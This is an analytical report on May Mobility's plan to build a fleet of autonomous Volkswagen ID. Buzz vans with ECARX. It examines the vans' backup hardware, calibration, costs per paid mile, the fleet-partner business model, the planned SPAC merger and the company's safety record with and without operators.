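| Driving computer | Take over | A second computer that can carry out a safe stop |
| A sensor | Look out of the window | Another sensor, preferably of a different type, covering the same area |

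These backups must take over immediately but work for only a short time. A van braking moderately from 30 miles an hour takes about four and a half seconds and 30 metres to stop. If it first has to leave a junction or reach the kerb, it needs working steering and power for longer.

Such failures can be common across a large fleet even if they are rare for any one car. If electronic brake control failed once in every million hours of driving (an invented figure), someone who drives an hour a day would wait about 2,700 years for a failure, on average. Ten thousand vans that each drive 12 hours a day would have one about every eight days. If the backup then failed to work one time in a thousand, the fleet would lose both systems about once every 23 years.

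That calculation assumes the two systems fail independently. If both draw power from one battery, or their wires run through the same connector, a single fault can disable them together, and the backup helps far less than calculated. Engineers therefore have to separate the power supplies, wiring and controllers as well as duplicate the motors. This separation is difficult to add to a finished van and much easier for the carmaker to build in.

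Mobileye described duplicate computers and overlapping sensors in the ID. Buzz AD, but it did not describe the van's backup steering, brakes or power. It said the system was for a "special version" of the ID. Buzz that had been in development for autonomous driving since 2021. MOIA's production version has a longer wheelbase and a raised roof. Volkswagen evidently decided that adding a kit to the standard van would not be enough, although some of the changes may be for passengers' comfort rather than safety.

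### Calibration and validation

After installing the sensors, engineers have to calibrate them by measuring exactly where each one sits and which way it points. If the recorded direction of a camera is wrong by one degree, the software will misplace a car 50 metres away by nearly 90 centimetres, and one 100 metres away by about half a lane. The camera and lidar data may then conflict about whether the car is in the van's path.

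The sensors also have to stay calibrated. Potholes, car washes and minor knocks can shift them, and a workshop that replaces a bumper may also replace the sensors in it. May Mobility could calibrate a few dozen research vehicles by hand, but for thousands of vans it needs a quick procedure that a fleet partner's depot can carry out, and software that detects when a sensor has moved.

The driving software needs adjusting as well. When it compares possible manoeuvres, it simulates how the vehicle will move, and an ID. Buzz is heavier than a Sienna and slows partly by using its motor as a generator. If the simulation has the van stopping in 30 metres when the van actually needs 33, every manoeuvre will appear slightly safer than it is.

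Validation tests whether the whole vehicle behaves as intended. Engineers can start by disconnecting parts on a test track, for example cutting power to the main brakes at different speeds and checking that the van still stops in its lane. Road tests with a safety operator then show how the system handles real traffic. May's experience with the Sienna should shorten the road tests, because much of the software will carry over. It helps less with the track tests, because the ID. Buzz has different steering, brakes and electronics.

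Volkswagen's own progress suggests that May's schedule is tight. MOIA presented the production version of the ID. Buzz AD in June 2025, four years after development began, and Walsroder Zeitung reported that series production would start in Hanover in 2027. *Volkswagen enters the robotaxi race with a shared shuttle service in Hamburg* (Popa, 2026) reports that MOIA's vans there still had safety operators on board in July 2026. May wants to go from choosing a van to delivering production vehicles in roughly one to two years. It starts with a driving system that already works on another vehicle, which saves a lot of time. But Volkswagen could redesign its own van as it went along, and it was still due to take about six years to reach series production.

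### What ECARX has agreed to supply

In May 2026, ECARX expected to provide most of the hardware. It would design custom central computers and a complete set of lidar, radar, cameras and motion sensors, fit them to a van chosen jointly with May Mobility, and deliver the vehicles ready to run. The Next Web (2026) took this to mean that May Mobility would get a vehicle designed around its software and would no longer have to adapt the software to vehicles designed for human drivers.

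ECARX's job sounds smaller in the November reports. Monika wrote that ECARX would provide "integration and vehicle-adaptation engineering services" for May Mobility's driving kit, and Gasgoo's other report describes the same services. Both mention the custom computer and sensors only when they recount the May 2026 agreement. The choice of van also weakens The Next Web's interpretation, since the standard ID. Buzz is designed for human drivers.

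ECARX's role may really have narrowed. It would normally be keen to announce that it was supplying computers and sensors for 10,000 vehicles, which would probably bring in more money than engineering services. US restrictions on Chinese-linked vehicle technology could give May a reason to buy some parts elsewhere, although neither Gasgoo report suggests that May has done so.

The difference could also be one of wording, because "May Mobility's autonomous driving kit" could still contain a computer and sensors from ECARX. Monika described the vehicle work as an extension of the collaboration, and Gasgoo described it as progress under the original agreement. Neither reported that ECARX had given up any part of its role. But the two reports are not really independent, because both appear to draw on ECARX's own announcement.

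A third possible explanation is timing. The road tests are due to begin less than a year after the two companies announced their agreement, which leaves little time to design and test a new computer and a full set of sensors. May could use its existing kit in the test vans and switch to ECARX's hardware for the production vans in 2028. Stumpf wrote that May wants to use its "existing tech stack" in the ID. Buzz, which fits this explanation, though he may only have meant the software.

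ECARX has probably begun the engineering while still negotiating to supply the hardware. Engineering is the only part of its current role that has been clearly reported. The May 2026 agreement left its scope open to further talks, and the partners' estimate of about $750 million for the whole project dates from when ECARX also expected to supply the hardware. If May Mobility changes the computer or sensors between the test vans and the production vans, it will have to repeat much of the calibration and validation.

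ECARX agreed to supply digital cockpits for several Volkswagen models in Latin America (ECARX, 2025). A cockpit computer runs the screens, maps and entertainment, and supplying one does not give ECARX permission to control a van's steering and brakes.

### Whether Volkswagen sells a van ready for other companies' software

Volkswagen offers the ID. Buzz AD as a complete package. *Volkswagen Will Sell You An ID. Buzz Robotaxi* (Dnistran, 2025) reported that companies and municipalities would be able to order fleets from 2026. The van has four passenger seats, a driver's seat and a luggage rack in place of the front passenger seat. MOIA's package includes Mobileye's driving system, fleet-management software and help with training and launching a service. May does not need most of this package because it wants to supply the driving system itself.

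In October 2026, at a Berlin conference held by the chip company Nvidia, Volkswagen's van division, Volkswagen Commercial Vehicles, exhibited a version that looks more suitable. This autonomous ID. Buzz has Nvidia's Hyperion 10, a standard set of computers and sensors for self-driving vehicles. When Nvidia introduced Hyperion 10 in 2025, it had 14 cameras, nine radars, 12 ultrasonic sensors and one lidar, compared with nine lidars on the Mobileye version. Potter explained in *Volvo, Mercedes And VW Turn To Nvidia For European Self-Driving Push* that a carmaker can run Nvidia's driving software on Hyperion or use its own.

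Volkswagen presented the ID. Buzz as a platform for different driving systems, according to 凤凰网's *英伟达GTC柏林扩大欧洲自动驾驶合作* (2026), a Chinese report on Nvidia's GTC Berlin conference. Salisbury (2026), in *Volkswagen Commercial Vehicles showcases the autonomous ID. Buzz*, described an offer that included integration engineering and vehicle validation as well as the base vehicle. An outside developer such as May would need this help with the steering, brakes and backup systems.

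Volkswagen is advertising a van that other companies' software could drive, but it is less clear whether anyone can buy one yet. The van in Berlin was a stationary exhibit, and Potter noted that none of the Hyperion projects on show was running as a full commercial service. Salisbury, Potter and 凤凰网 did not name May as a customer.

May Mobility would benefit from using a prepared van because Volkswagen would take responsibility for the hardest mechanical changes, and May Mobility could concentrate on the driving. The company announced its choice of the ID. Buzz about three weeks after the Berlin exhibit, and the two events could be connected. The timing is weak evidence, though, because ECARX had already said in May that the partners had identified a van.

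The description of ECARX's work suggests otherwise. If Volkswagen were supplying a van that already had an interface and backups, ECARX would have less "vehicle adaptation" to do. Hyperion also comes with its own computers and sensors, which would replace the ones ECARX planned to design. The November reports refer simply to the ID. Buzz and don't mention the AD version or Nvidia.

May might instead buy the body of the ID. Buzz AD, with its backup systems but without the equipment from Mobileye or Nvidia. This is the most sensible choice for engineering reasons, since May would keep its own kit and Volkswagen would handle the parts that are hardest for an outsider to change. But Volkswagen would have to be willing to help a competitor of MOIA. If it refuses, May and ECARX will have to build the backup systems into a standard van themselves, and production deliveries in 2028 would then look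 very ambitious.

### US availability and May's dates

Volkswagen currently offers no new model of the ID. Buzz in the United States. Carscoops' *Volkswagen’s ID. Buzz Comeback Slips To 2028* (2026) gives the history. The van reached American showrooms in November 2024 as a 2025 model. In December 2025, Volkswagen told dealers that it would skip the 2026 model year. In May 2026 it announced an updated 2027 model for the autumn, but on 24 September it told dealers that this would become a 2028 model, a delay InsideEVs also reported.

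The delay is shorter than the 2028 model year suggests. American model years start well before the calendar years they are named after, and Carscoops expected the 2028 van in the first half of 2027.

| | Volkswagen's plan for the US van | May's plan |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2027 | 2028 model due some time in the first half of the year | Road tests begin |
| 2028 | 2028 model should already be on sale | First production vehicles delivered |

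The delay should therefore not affect May's production date, provided that Volkswagen doesn't postpone the van again. It is more of a problem for testing, because May will probably have to use 2025 vans or early examples of the new model if tests begin before that model arrives. The 2028 model will have updated software, a different charging socket, physical buttons on the steering wheel and the ability to power outside equipment. Most of these changes matter little for a taxi, but the new software could alter how the van responds to the driving kit, so May would have to repeat some tests on the version it intends to deliver.

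Low US sales of the ID. Buzz could help May get Volkswagen's attention. Carscoops counted 6,140 US sales in 2025 and 2,481 in the first half of 2026. May's worldwide target of more than 10,000 vans exceeds the total for those 18 months. A firm order of that size would give Volkswagen a reason to open up the van's controls, but May's fleet partners would have to place the order.

The van may also change before the fleet is complete. Pappas reported in *VW Knows What's Wrong With The ID Buzz* (2026) that Volkswagen is developing a second generation of the ID. Buzz on its new Scalable Systems Platform. Volkswagen expects to use that platform first in another model, before the end of the decade, and Pappas gave no launch date for the new van. If it arrives before 2031, May will have to either buy enough of the old model while it is still in production or adapt its kit to a vehicle with different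 electronics. Volkswagen's brand chief, Thomas Schäfer, wants the next van to be cheaper, so some fleet partners may prefer to wait for it.

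## What the vans would cost and who would pay

May Mobility wants other companies to buy the 10,000 vans and make money from the rides, so whether the fleet will exist depends largely on the price of each van. May aims to at least halve the cost of its vehicles, but it has not published the current cost.

### A target without a baseline

May Mobility and ECARX use "all-in cost" to mean the full cost of one autonomous vehicle that is ready to run. When they announced their framework agreement in May 2026, ECARX said they aimed to cut this cost by at least 50% by 2028. May Mobility repeated the percentage in November and said the comparison was with its current-generation vehicle, but EconoTimes found no deadline or calculation in that announcement. The 2028 deadline may still apply, since May Mobility also wants to deliver its first production vans that year.

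The Next Web's *Geely-backed ECARX signs $750 million deal to build purpose-built robotaxis* (2026) describes the target differently, as a 50% cut in the cost of each vehicle's self-driving hardware compared with industry benchmarks. That would be much easier to meet because it excludes the cost of the van. ECARX's own wording is a better guide to the target.

The baseline matters because May is moving to a more expensive base vehicle. In 2025, a new Toyota Sienna started at about $40,000 in the United States and an ID. Buzz at about $60,000. Suppose, as an invented example, that one of May's current Siennas costs $200,000 in total, including $160,000 for the driving kit and its installation. Halving the total to $100,000 with an ID. Buzz would leave $40,000 for the kit and installation, so May would have to cut their cost by three-quarters.

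At those list prices, the target would be impossible to meet if a current vehicle cost $120,000 or less, because the van alone would use up the budget. So either May's present vehicles cost well over $120,000 each or the company is counting on a large discount from Volkswagen, and both are plausible.

"All-in" could also include a share of the engineering. If adapting the van cost $50 million (another invented figure), that would add $100,000 to each of 500 vans but only $5,000 to each of 10,000. Some of the promised saving may come from volume alone. This makes the plan somewhat circular, since the low price meant to attract large orders from fleet partners depends on those orders. The first buyers, in 2028, will probably either pay more than later ones or need May or ECARX to absorb the difference.

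### What $750 million would buy

ECARX estimated that the project would be worth about $750 million over its whole duration, the only dollar figure either company has given for it. Spread over 10,000 vans, that is $75,000 each. But ECARX made the estimate six months before the 10,000 target, when it expected to deliver only "up to thousands" of vehicles.

| Vans delivered | $750 million divided by the number of vans |
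|---|---|
| 3,000 | $250,000 |
| 5,000 | $150,000 |
| 7,500 | $100,000 |
| 10,000 | $75,000 |

It is also unclear whether the estimate includes the van itself. ECARX said it would deliver a "turnkey AV", which suggests a complete vehicle. But if $75,000 had to cover a $60,000 van, only $15,000 would be left for the computers, lidar, radar, cameras, backup systems and installation, which looks far too low. If the estimate excludes the van, the total comes to about $135,000 per van before any discount.

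ECARX most likely had in mind either a few thousand complete vehicles or a larger number of kits without vans. In either case, $75,000 is not a reliable estimate of what a fleet partner would pay. The sum is also less firm than The Next Web's headline suggests, because ECARX said the actual value was still subject to negotiation and definitive agreements.

The May project would still be big for ECARX, worth roughly 70% of a year's sales, spread over several years. The company expects revenue of $1.0 billion to $1.1 billion in 2026, according to 金融界's *亿咖通科技(ECX.US)发布2026年第三季度业绩* (2026), a Chinese report on its third-quarter results.

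### Import duty, chip prices and Charlton

Volkswagen builds the ID. Buzz in Hanover, so vans for American fleets will be subject to import duty. The finished Siennas are not, because they are made in the United States, as Uber noted when it announced its partnership with May. The duty on a van with a declared value of $50,000 is $7,500 at 15%, the rate the United States agreed with the European Union for cars in 2025, and $12,500 at 25%. American car tariffs have changed several times since early 2025, and nobody can know the rate for 2028.

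The bill also depends on where the partners install the kit. If they install it in Europe and ship a finished robotaxi worth $100,000, they pay duty on the whole amount, or $15,000 at the 15% rate. If they install it in the United States, they pay the vehicle duty only on the base van, although imported sensors and computers may have their own duties. Vans for European cities would avoid the American duty, but May has not said how many of the 10,000 would go there.

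The Next Web reported that the vehicles and sensors would come from factories outside China to comply with US rules on connected vehicles. This may raise their price, since Chinese companies make some of the cheapest lidar. Memory chips have also become more expensive. ECARX's gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct cost of what it sells, was only 7% in the third quarter of 2026, which 金融界 attributed to the prices of memory and circuit boards. ECARX has responded partly by adjusting its own prices, according to Gasgoo's *ECARX Technology Q3 revenue reaches $241 million, up 10% year over year* (2026). With such a thin margin, ECARX cannot give May much of a discount out of its own profit, so the saving has to come from cheaper parts or a simpler design.

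ECARX knows how to build electronics cheaply and in large numbers. It shipped about 721,000 sets of products in the quarter for $223 million, or roughly $310 a set. Most of these go into ordinary cars, where a screen fault is a nuisance. A robotaxi computer needs to be far more powerful and have a backup, and ECARX would build it only in the thousands, so not all of that experience will help lower the price.

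Gasgoo reports that Charlton Intelligence.ai's supply-chain work with ECARX is meant to help May improve its "vehicle cost structure", but Charlton's contribution remains vague. It could include negotiating with parts makers, finding factories outside China, combining orders or arranging transport. Charlton will presumably want a fee or a share of the savings, which is also part of the all-in cost.

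### The cost of the van per paid mile

A fleet partner will care less about the purchase price than about how much of it each paid mile has to recover. The calculation is simple:

$$\text{vehicle cost per paid mile} = \frac{V}{L \times p}$$

The vehicle cost per paid mile is the van's all-in cost divided by the number of miles it drives with a paying rider before it wears out. A van that costs $100,000, lasts 300,000 miles and carries a paying rider for 60% of them would cost about 56 cents per paid mile ($100,000 divided by 180,000). Halving the van's all-in cost would save 28 cents per paid mile. The cost, lifespan and share of paid miles are illustrative, since May has published none of them.

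| All-in cost | 300,000 miles, 60% paid | 300,000 miles, 40% paid | 150,000 miles, 60% paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| $200,000 | $1.11 | $1.67 | $2.22 |
| $100,000 | $0.56 | $0.83 | $1.11 |
| $50,000 | $0.28 | $0.42 | $0.56 |

How long the van lasts matters as much as its price. A $50,000 van that wears out after 150,000 miles costs the same per paid mile as a $100,000 van that lasts twice as long. If May reached its target with cheaper sensors that failed early, the fleet partner would gain little.

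The share of miles that are paid depends partly on trip length. In September 2026, May Mobility counted 550,000 rides over 1.1 million miles, an average of two miles per ride, according to KSL's *May Mobility to list on Nasdaq via $1.4 billion SPAC deal*, a Reuters story. If a van drives one mile empty to collect a passenger for a two-mile ride, 67% of its miles are paid. For a six-mile ride with the same empty mile, the figure is 86%. May's past services were mostly small and local, and ride-hailing trips in big cities would probably be longer, which would raise the paid share.

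The formula leaves out interest. A partner that borrowed the full $100,000 at 8% over five years would pay about $21,700 in interest, adding 12 cents to the cost of each paid mile. Lenders may also charge higher interest on loans for robotaxis than for ordinary vans, because with hardly any second-hand market, they can't easily estimate resale value.

### The costs that do not halve

Removing the driver leaves other operating costs, which the van's lower price doesn't reduce. Nordqvist lists vehicle cleaning, roadside support, insurance and customer service, and the need to keep each vehicle earning for enough hours a day. The van also has to be charged, staff have to answer its requests for help, and the ride-hailing platform takes a commission.

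This example uses invented but plausible figures. A van runs 12 hours a day at an average of 15 miles an hour, with a paying rider for 60% of the distance. It covers 108 paid miles a day, or about 39,000 a year, and riders pay $2.50 a mile.

| Cost | Assumption | Cents per paid mile now | Cents per paid mile if the vehicle's cost halves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle | $100,000 over 300,000 miles | 56 | 28 |
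| Electricity | 0.47 kilowatt-hours a mile at 20 cents each | 16 | 16 |
| Cleaning, parking and repairs | $30 a day | 28 | 28 |
| Insurance | $10,000 a year | 25 | 25 |
| Remote staff | One person at $30 an hour for every 15 vans | 22 | 22 |
| Platform commission | 20% of the fare | 50 | 50 |
| Total | | 197 | 169 |

Halving the cost of the vehicle lowers the total cost by only about 14%. But the money left over from a $2.50 fare rises by about half, from 53 cents to 81 cents. That money has to cover the interest, May's fee and the fleet partner's profit, so meeting the cost target could still determine whether anybody wants to buy the vans.

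Staffing affects the cost per paid mile more than the vehicle's price does. A safety operator who costs $30 an hour adds $3.33 to every paid mile, because the van covers only nine in that hour. This is more than the whole fare and about 12 times what halving the vehicle's cost would save. A fleet partner could accept an expensive van, but not an operator in each one. Remote staff are cheaper only if each of them can look after many vans. With one person for every five vans instead of every 15, their cost would rise from 22 cents per paid mile to 67, an increase larger than the saving from halving the vehicle's cost.

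These proportions depend on the assumptions. If the van cost $200,000, it would be the largest single expense, and halving its price would save 56 cents. The missing baseline also matters because the lower the current cost is, the less May's target is worth to its partners.

### How Autonomy-as-a-Service divides the work

May once sold a more complete service. *Transformative AVs for Cities + Fleets*, by its chief executive, Olson (2024), described a business that sold companies and governments long-term contracts for self-driving fleets and planned to license its software later. May has begun that move with Autonomy-as-a-Service. According to Nordqvist, its partners look after the vans, but May still runs the self-driving service.

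| Task | Who does it |
|---|---|
| Buying and owning the van | Fleet partner |
| Storing it and doing routine maintenance | Fleet partner, at its own depot |
| Driving | May's system |
| Helping the van remotely | Probably May, as operator of the autonomous service |
| Finding riders and assigning trips | Ride-hailing platform |
| Insuring the van and paying for crashes | Not public |

May built a software interface that links its fleet to the ride-hailing apps and handles pick-ups. It announced the interface in Automotive World's *May Mobility launches Ride-Hail API, signaling readiness to scale autonomous deployments globally*. A single interface that works with several apps could be valuable to a fleet owner, because a van that is idle on one app could take a trip from another. It is not clear whether Uber or Lyft would allow this.

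Leaving the purchase to partners lets May grow without raising the money for the vans itself, and concentrate on the driving. Ten thousand vans at $100,000 each would cost $1 billion, about three times the most May can raise from its planned stock market listing.

The fleet partner takes on most of the financial risk in return. If too few people want rides, the partner still owns the vans. If a cheaper model arrives in 2030, the partner's vans lose value. The partner also depends on May more than an ordinary taxi company depends on any one driver. If May went out of business or stopped supporting the ID. Buzz, the partner would be left with electric vans carrying expensive equipment that no longer worked, unless another company could adapt its software to them.

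A software fault could also stop every van at once. In the example above, a van works for about 1,670 days, so it has to recover $60 a day to pay for itself. A fault that stopped 10,000 vans for a month would leave their owners about $18 million short. A careful buyer would want May to cover such losses, which would return some of the risk to May.

Who carries the risk of low demand will depend largely on how May charges its partners. If May charged a fixed monthly fee for each van, the partner would carry all of that risk. A fee per paid mile or a share of the fare would spread it between them and give May a reason to keep the vans busy. May has not published its fees, and it may well negotiate a different arrangement with each partner.

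Insurance is the most important gap. When a taxi driver causes a crash, the driver or the taxi company usually pays through an insurer. A partner that owns one of May's vans has no control over how it drives, so it would be reasonable for May to cover crashes that its system causes. But this could become one of May's largest expenses, and the more liability May accepts, the less asset-light its model is in practice.

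### What the partners have agreed to

May has announced partnerships with the ride-hailing platforms Uber, Lyft and Grab, and with CaoCao, which runs both a platform and its own fleets. May announced all four partnerships before it chose the ID. Buzz.

| Partner | Published terms | Vehicles |
|---|---|---|
| Uber (May 2025) | Several years; Uber offers riders a May vehicle on suitable trips, starting in Arlington, Texas | May provides Toyota Siennas and aims for "thousands" |
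| Lyft (Atlanta service launched in 2025) | Several years; financial terms not public | No number given |
| Grab (October 2025) | Several years; Grab invests an undisclosed sum and the companies connect their systems | No number given |
| CaoCao (June 2026) | Feasibility studies and pilot programmes, starting in Europe | CaoCao owns and operates the fleet; no number given |

The agreement with Uber fits the new business model least well. Uber said that May would provide the fleet, so May has to find the vehicles, even if it arranges for somebody else to own them. Uber committed to offering rides in them but did not announce a minimum number of trips, a price or an order.

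Grab has invested in May. According to Grab's *May Mobility to Expand Its AV Technology into Southeast Asia* (2025), the companies planned to connect May's driving system to the software Grab uses to manage its fleets, match riders with vehicles and plan routes. May would also use Grab's maps to study the region's roads. The companies were planning a first deployment together but gave no city, date or fleet size. Most of this work would be useful with any vehicle, so the switch to the ID. Buzz should not disrupt it much.

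CaoCao is the only one of the four that has publicly agreed to own a fleet. CaoCao and May Mobility (2026) said the Chinese company would own, maintain and operate the robotaxis while May supplied the self-driving technology. Olson also pointed to CaoCao's goal of deploying 100,000 robotaxis by 2030. A tenth of those would meet May's target, but the companies have agreed only to study the idea and run pilots.

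CaoCao also might not choose Volkswagens, because it belongs to the group around the Chinese carmaker Geely, which makes its own electric vehicles. The Next Web reported that Geely's founder, Li Shufu, is also the largest shareholder in ECARX. These ties make a partnership between May, ECARX and CaoCao more plausible, though perhaps with a Geely vehicle. CaoCao has no agreement with May in the United States, so the plan needs a different owner for the vans there.

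No fleet partner has publicly ordered any of the vans. Uber and Lyft could offer rides in them without owning them, and neither has said it will buy any. The plan depends on companies willing to spend hundreds of millions of dollars on vehicles and depots, and May has not named one in the United States. The lack of named buyers is not yet alarming, because the first production vans are more than a year away and few buyers would commit before seeing a price or a test result. A firm order in 2027, with a deposit, would be much better evidence of demand than another partnership.

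### May's finances and the planned merger

May will need money of its own to reach that point. According to Nordqvist, it had revenue of about $10 million in 2025, with a gross margin of 27%, and used about $93 million in cash. After the direct cost of its services, it had about $2.7 million left, enough for about 11 days of spending at that rate.

Ordinary fares can have supplied little of the revenue. May reported more than 400,000 rides by January 2025 and "nearly half a million" in its Grab announcement that October, so it gave roughly 100,000 rides in the year. That is about $100 of revenue per ride, many times the usual price of a two-mile trip. Most of the revenue presumably came from contracts with cities, companies and other partners. The 27% margin is therefore a poor guide to how profitable May would be on a ride-hailing app, where riders compare its price with a human driver's.

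In the long term, May hopes for a gross margin of up to 70% and an operating margin of up to 30% after also counting costs such as research and administration. That would leave 40% of revenue for those other costs. If they stayed near their present level of very roughly $96 million a year, May would need revenue of about $240 million, 24 times its 2025 revenue, to meet both targets.

With 10,000 vans on the road, $240 million comes to $24,000 a year from each, or about 61 cents per paid mile in the earlier example. In that example, a fleet partner had 53 cents left from each paid mile with a $100,000 van and 81 cents with a $50,000 one. On these invented figures, the partner could afford May's fee only with the cheaper van, which would leave about 20 cents per paid mile for interest and profit. Some of May's fee might pay for the remote staff already counted in the table, which would leave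 the partner a little more. But May's other costs would also grow with the fleet, so it would need a larger fee.

To finance itself in the meantime, May plans to go public by merging with ACP Holdings Acquisition Corp., a listed shell company known as a special purpose acquisition company, or SPAC. The deal, announced on 16 September 2026, puts May's enterprise value at about $1.4 billion, or 140 times its 2025 revenue. SPAC Research's *ACP Holdings Acquisition Corp* gives the deal's size as $1.774 billion. The two figures are probably consistent, because enterprise value excludes cash and the difference between them is close to the $337 million the deal could raise.

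Up to $217 million of the $337 million would come from ACP's trust account, which holds the money its shareholders paid in. Institutional and strategic investors have committed the other $120 million as a private investment alongside the merger. The trust money is much less certain, because ACP's shareholders can redeem their shares for cash before the merger closes, and every redemption reduces what May receives.

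| Share of the trust redeemed | Cash raised, before fees | How long it lasts at $93 million a year |
|---|---|---|
| None | $337 million | 3.6 years |
| Half | About $229 million | 2.5 years |
| 90% | About $142 million | 1.5 years |
| All | $120 million | 1.3 years |

Heavy redemptions are common. In most SPAC mergers in 2022 and 2023, shareholders took back the great majority of their money. Shareholders decide mainly on price. ACP raised $214.6 million in April 2026, which means about 21.5 million shares at the usual $10 each. A trust of $217 million therefore holds about $10.11 a share. SPAC Research listed the share price at $10.08, so shareholders would do slightly better by redeeming than by selling, and the price included almost no value for the merger beyond the cash. Those who bought ACP's original units also received half a warrant with each share. A warrant is a right to buy a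 share later, here for $11.50, and holders can usually keep it after redeeming, so they can still gain if May does well.

If the merger closed at the end of 2026 and May kept spending at its 2025 rate, $120 million would last until about April 2028, the year of the first production deliveries. The full $337 million would last until the summer of 2030, short of the 2031 target. May also has whatever remains of the roughly $445 million that KSL reported May had raised since 2017, and its income should grow. But it is about to test a new vehicle, prepare it for production and launch in more cities, all of which would normally raise its spending. May will probably have to raise money again before the fleet reaches 10,000.

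The merger is not certain. Both boards have approved it, and May expected to be trading on Nasdaq under the ticker MAY by the end of 2026, but Nordqvist noted that the merger still needed approval from shareholders, regulators and the exchange. SPAC Research, on an undated page, listed the deal as live and gave no date for the shareholders' vote. ACP has 18 months from its April 2026 listing to complete a merger, so a delay of some months would not end the deal, but it would hurt May more than ACP. May spends nearly $8 million a month, and the $120 million private investment also depends on the merger closing.

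## What May's service record shows about safety

May Mobility's plan depends on running the vans without safety operators. The company has done little driving so far, most of it with an operator on board, so its record is a limited guide to how safe the new fleet would be.

### Where May runs now

In September 2026, Nordqvist reported that May Mobility had commercial services in three US locations. In November 2024, the company had counted ten active deployments and expected 13 by the end of that year. Some of the ten may have been in Japan, but May has probably closed several of its small local services since then.

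One of the three current locations is Atlanta, where May works with Lyft. Nordqvist named the other two as driverless services in Eden Prairie, Minnesota, and Grand Rapids, Michigan, but "Michigan" is almost certainly a mistake for Minnesota, which also has a Grand Rapids. May once ran four Lexus shuttles in the Michigan city, but that service ended in April 2022 and always had an attendant on board, according to the City of Grand Rapids' *Grand Rapids Autonomous Vehicle Initiative #AVGR*. The Minnesota service, called goMARTI, has grown from about 70 stops to more than 150 across roughly 20 square miles.

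It is harder to tell whether the two Minnesota services are driver-out. In September 2025, SouthWest Transit's *SW Prime FAQs* (2025) told riders in Eden Prairie that operators would stay in the vehicles "for the foreseeable future". Help Me Connect's *GoMARTI*, an entry in a Minnesota state directory, still listed an operator on board at all times in February 2026. Nordqvist's report is newer than both and attributes the driver-out claim to the company. The company also said in May 2026 that it was preparing new driverless deployments. Most likely, May Mobility removed the operators in mid-2026, so these services would have run driver-out for only a few months by November.

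| Place | Service | Safety operator |
|---|---|---|
| Sun City, Arizona | Weekday demonstration service from late 2023 | None |
| Ann Arbor, Michigan | Driver-out tests from November 2024 | None in those tests |
| Peachtree Corners, Georgia | Public service, driver-out since February 2025 | None |
| Grand Rapids, Minnesota | On-demand rides since September 2022 | On board in February 2026; none by September 2026, according to Nordqvist |
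| Eden Prairie, Minnesota | Rides between fixed stops since 2025 | On board in September 2025; none by September 2026, according to Nordqvist |
| Atlanta, Georgia | Lyft rides since 2025 | On board at launch |
| Arlington, Texas | Uber rides planned for late 2026 or early 2027 | Due to be on board at launch |

Robotics and Automation News' *May Mobility launches first driverless transit service in Arizona* said the Sun City vehicles would run on weekdays. Curiosity Lab's *May Mobility Now Offers Autonomous Driverless Rides in Peachtree Corners* (2025) later called that service a demonstration. The Peachtree Corners service may have ended, since Nordqvist does not list it among the current locations.

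The Minnesota launches also make it less certain that the three driver-out deployments in May's November figures were Sun City, Ann Arbor and Peachtree Corners. If May counts only services that are still running, the three could be the two in Minnesota and one other.

These services have mostly been easier than big-city ride-hailing. In Eden Prairie, five autonomous vehicles drive only inside a set zone, according to SouthWest Transit's *SW Prime (On-demand Rideshare)*. The wider service they belong to runs from 5:30 a.m. to 7 p.m. on weekdays, closes earlier on Saturdays and lists no Sunday hours. A taxi fleet earns much of its money on Friday and Saturday nights, when it is dark and more drivers and pedestrians are drunk.

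Grand Rapids is demanding in a different way, because of its winters. MnDOT's *goMARTI* (2025), the Minnesota transport department's report on the first phase, described the project as a winter-weather pilot. KAXE (2025), a local radio station, reported that the sensors stop working below 0°F (−18°C) and operators then drive by hand. The service shuts down at −22°F (−30°C). A van without an operator would therefore have to stop below 0°F, when an operator could have kept it running. To run the ID. Buzz all year without operators, May will have to solve this problem or avoid cold cities.

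The ride-hailing services are at an earlier stage. METRO Magazine reported in 2025 that both the Lyft and Uber services would start with standby operators and later run without them. Uber originally expected to launch in Arlington by the end of 2025, but that date has slipped by about a year.

### What the 1.1 million miles cover

May's mileage total has hardly changed while its ride count has grown. May Mobility (2026) counted more than 525,000 rides and 1.1 million autonomous miles when it introduced its latest software in May 2026. By September, it had 550,000 rides and still 1.1 million miles. In November, EconoTimes reported more than 600,000 rides and 1.1 million miles across the United States and Japan.

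Another 75,000 rides at May's average of two miles each should have added about 150,000 miles. Rounding could hide part of the increase, and the newer rides may have been shorter than average. The company may also have reused an old mileage figure.

May's three current sites cannot have produced the whole September total, though Nordqvist attributed it to May's "current commercial services". May had already given 300,000 rides by 2022, many of them in low-speed shuttles on short routes. The total therefore combines rides from several types of vehicle, several generations of software and very different streets.

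May has not said how many of the miles were driver-out, but its ride counts give a rough upper limit. It had given a little over 400,000 rides when its first commercial driver-out service began in February 2025. It has given about 200,000 since, which comes to about 400,000 miles at the average ride length. Even if all of those miles had been driver-out, they would be only a little over a third of the total. The true share must be much lower, because the Lyft service started with operators and both Minnesota services had them for most of that period. The demonstrations in Sun City and Ann Arbor would add a little to the driver-out miles.

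An operator can prevent a crash that the software would have caused. KFF Health News' *People With Disabilities Hope Autonomous Vehicles Deliver Independence* described an operator in Grand Rapids who kept his hands cupped around the steering wheel while the computer drove. The vans there drove themselves about 90% of the time, and operators handled the complicated situations. The software therefore did the easier driving, with a person ready to correct it.

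If operators had prevented one crash every 20,000 miles (an invented figure), they would have prevented 55 crashes over 1.1 million miles, and none would appear in a crash count. To estimate how the vans would have done without operators, May would have to review each operator takeover and simulate what the software would have done next. It would also need to publish the results, since outsiders have no other way to separate the software's performance from the operators'.

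### How remote staff help a van with no operator

When nobody in the van can take over, staff elsewhere help it through situations it cannot resolve, which the industry calls remote assistance. The staff usually give the van information or permission instead of driving it by remote control, so it still steers and brakes itself.

A typical request might begin when the van meets a lorry unloading in its lane. The van slows or stops and sends a control centre live camera images with a question, such as whether the lorry is parked or waiting in traffic. A member of staff looks at the images and answers, and might also approve a path round the lorry, tell the van to wait or send it another way. Before the van sets off, it uses its own sensors to check that the way is still clear, because a cyclist may have arrived since the person looked. If the van can't continue, staff can talk to the passengers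 and send somebody to collect the van.

Remote staff are a poor substitute for a safety operator when a crash is seconds away. At 30 miles an hour, a van covers about 13 metres a second, and a remote worker has to notice the request and understand the scene before responding. An operator with hands around the wheel can react at once. Removing the operator leaves all the urgent decisions to the software, however good the remote staff are.

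The mobile connection can also fail. A Level 4 van must be able to reach a safe stop without human help, so losing the connection should not by itself cause a crash. A van that needs no help can keep driving or pull over, depending on its rules, but one that is waiting for an answer must stay put until the connection returns or a crew arrives. Waiting there is safe for its passengers, but the van could block an ambulance.

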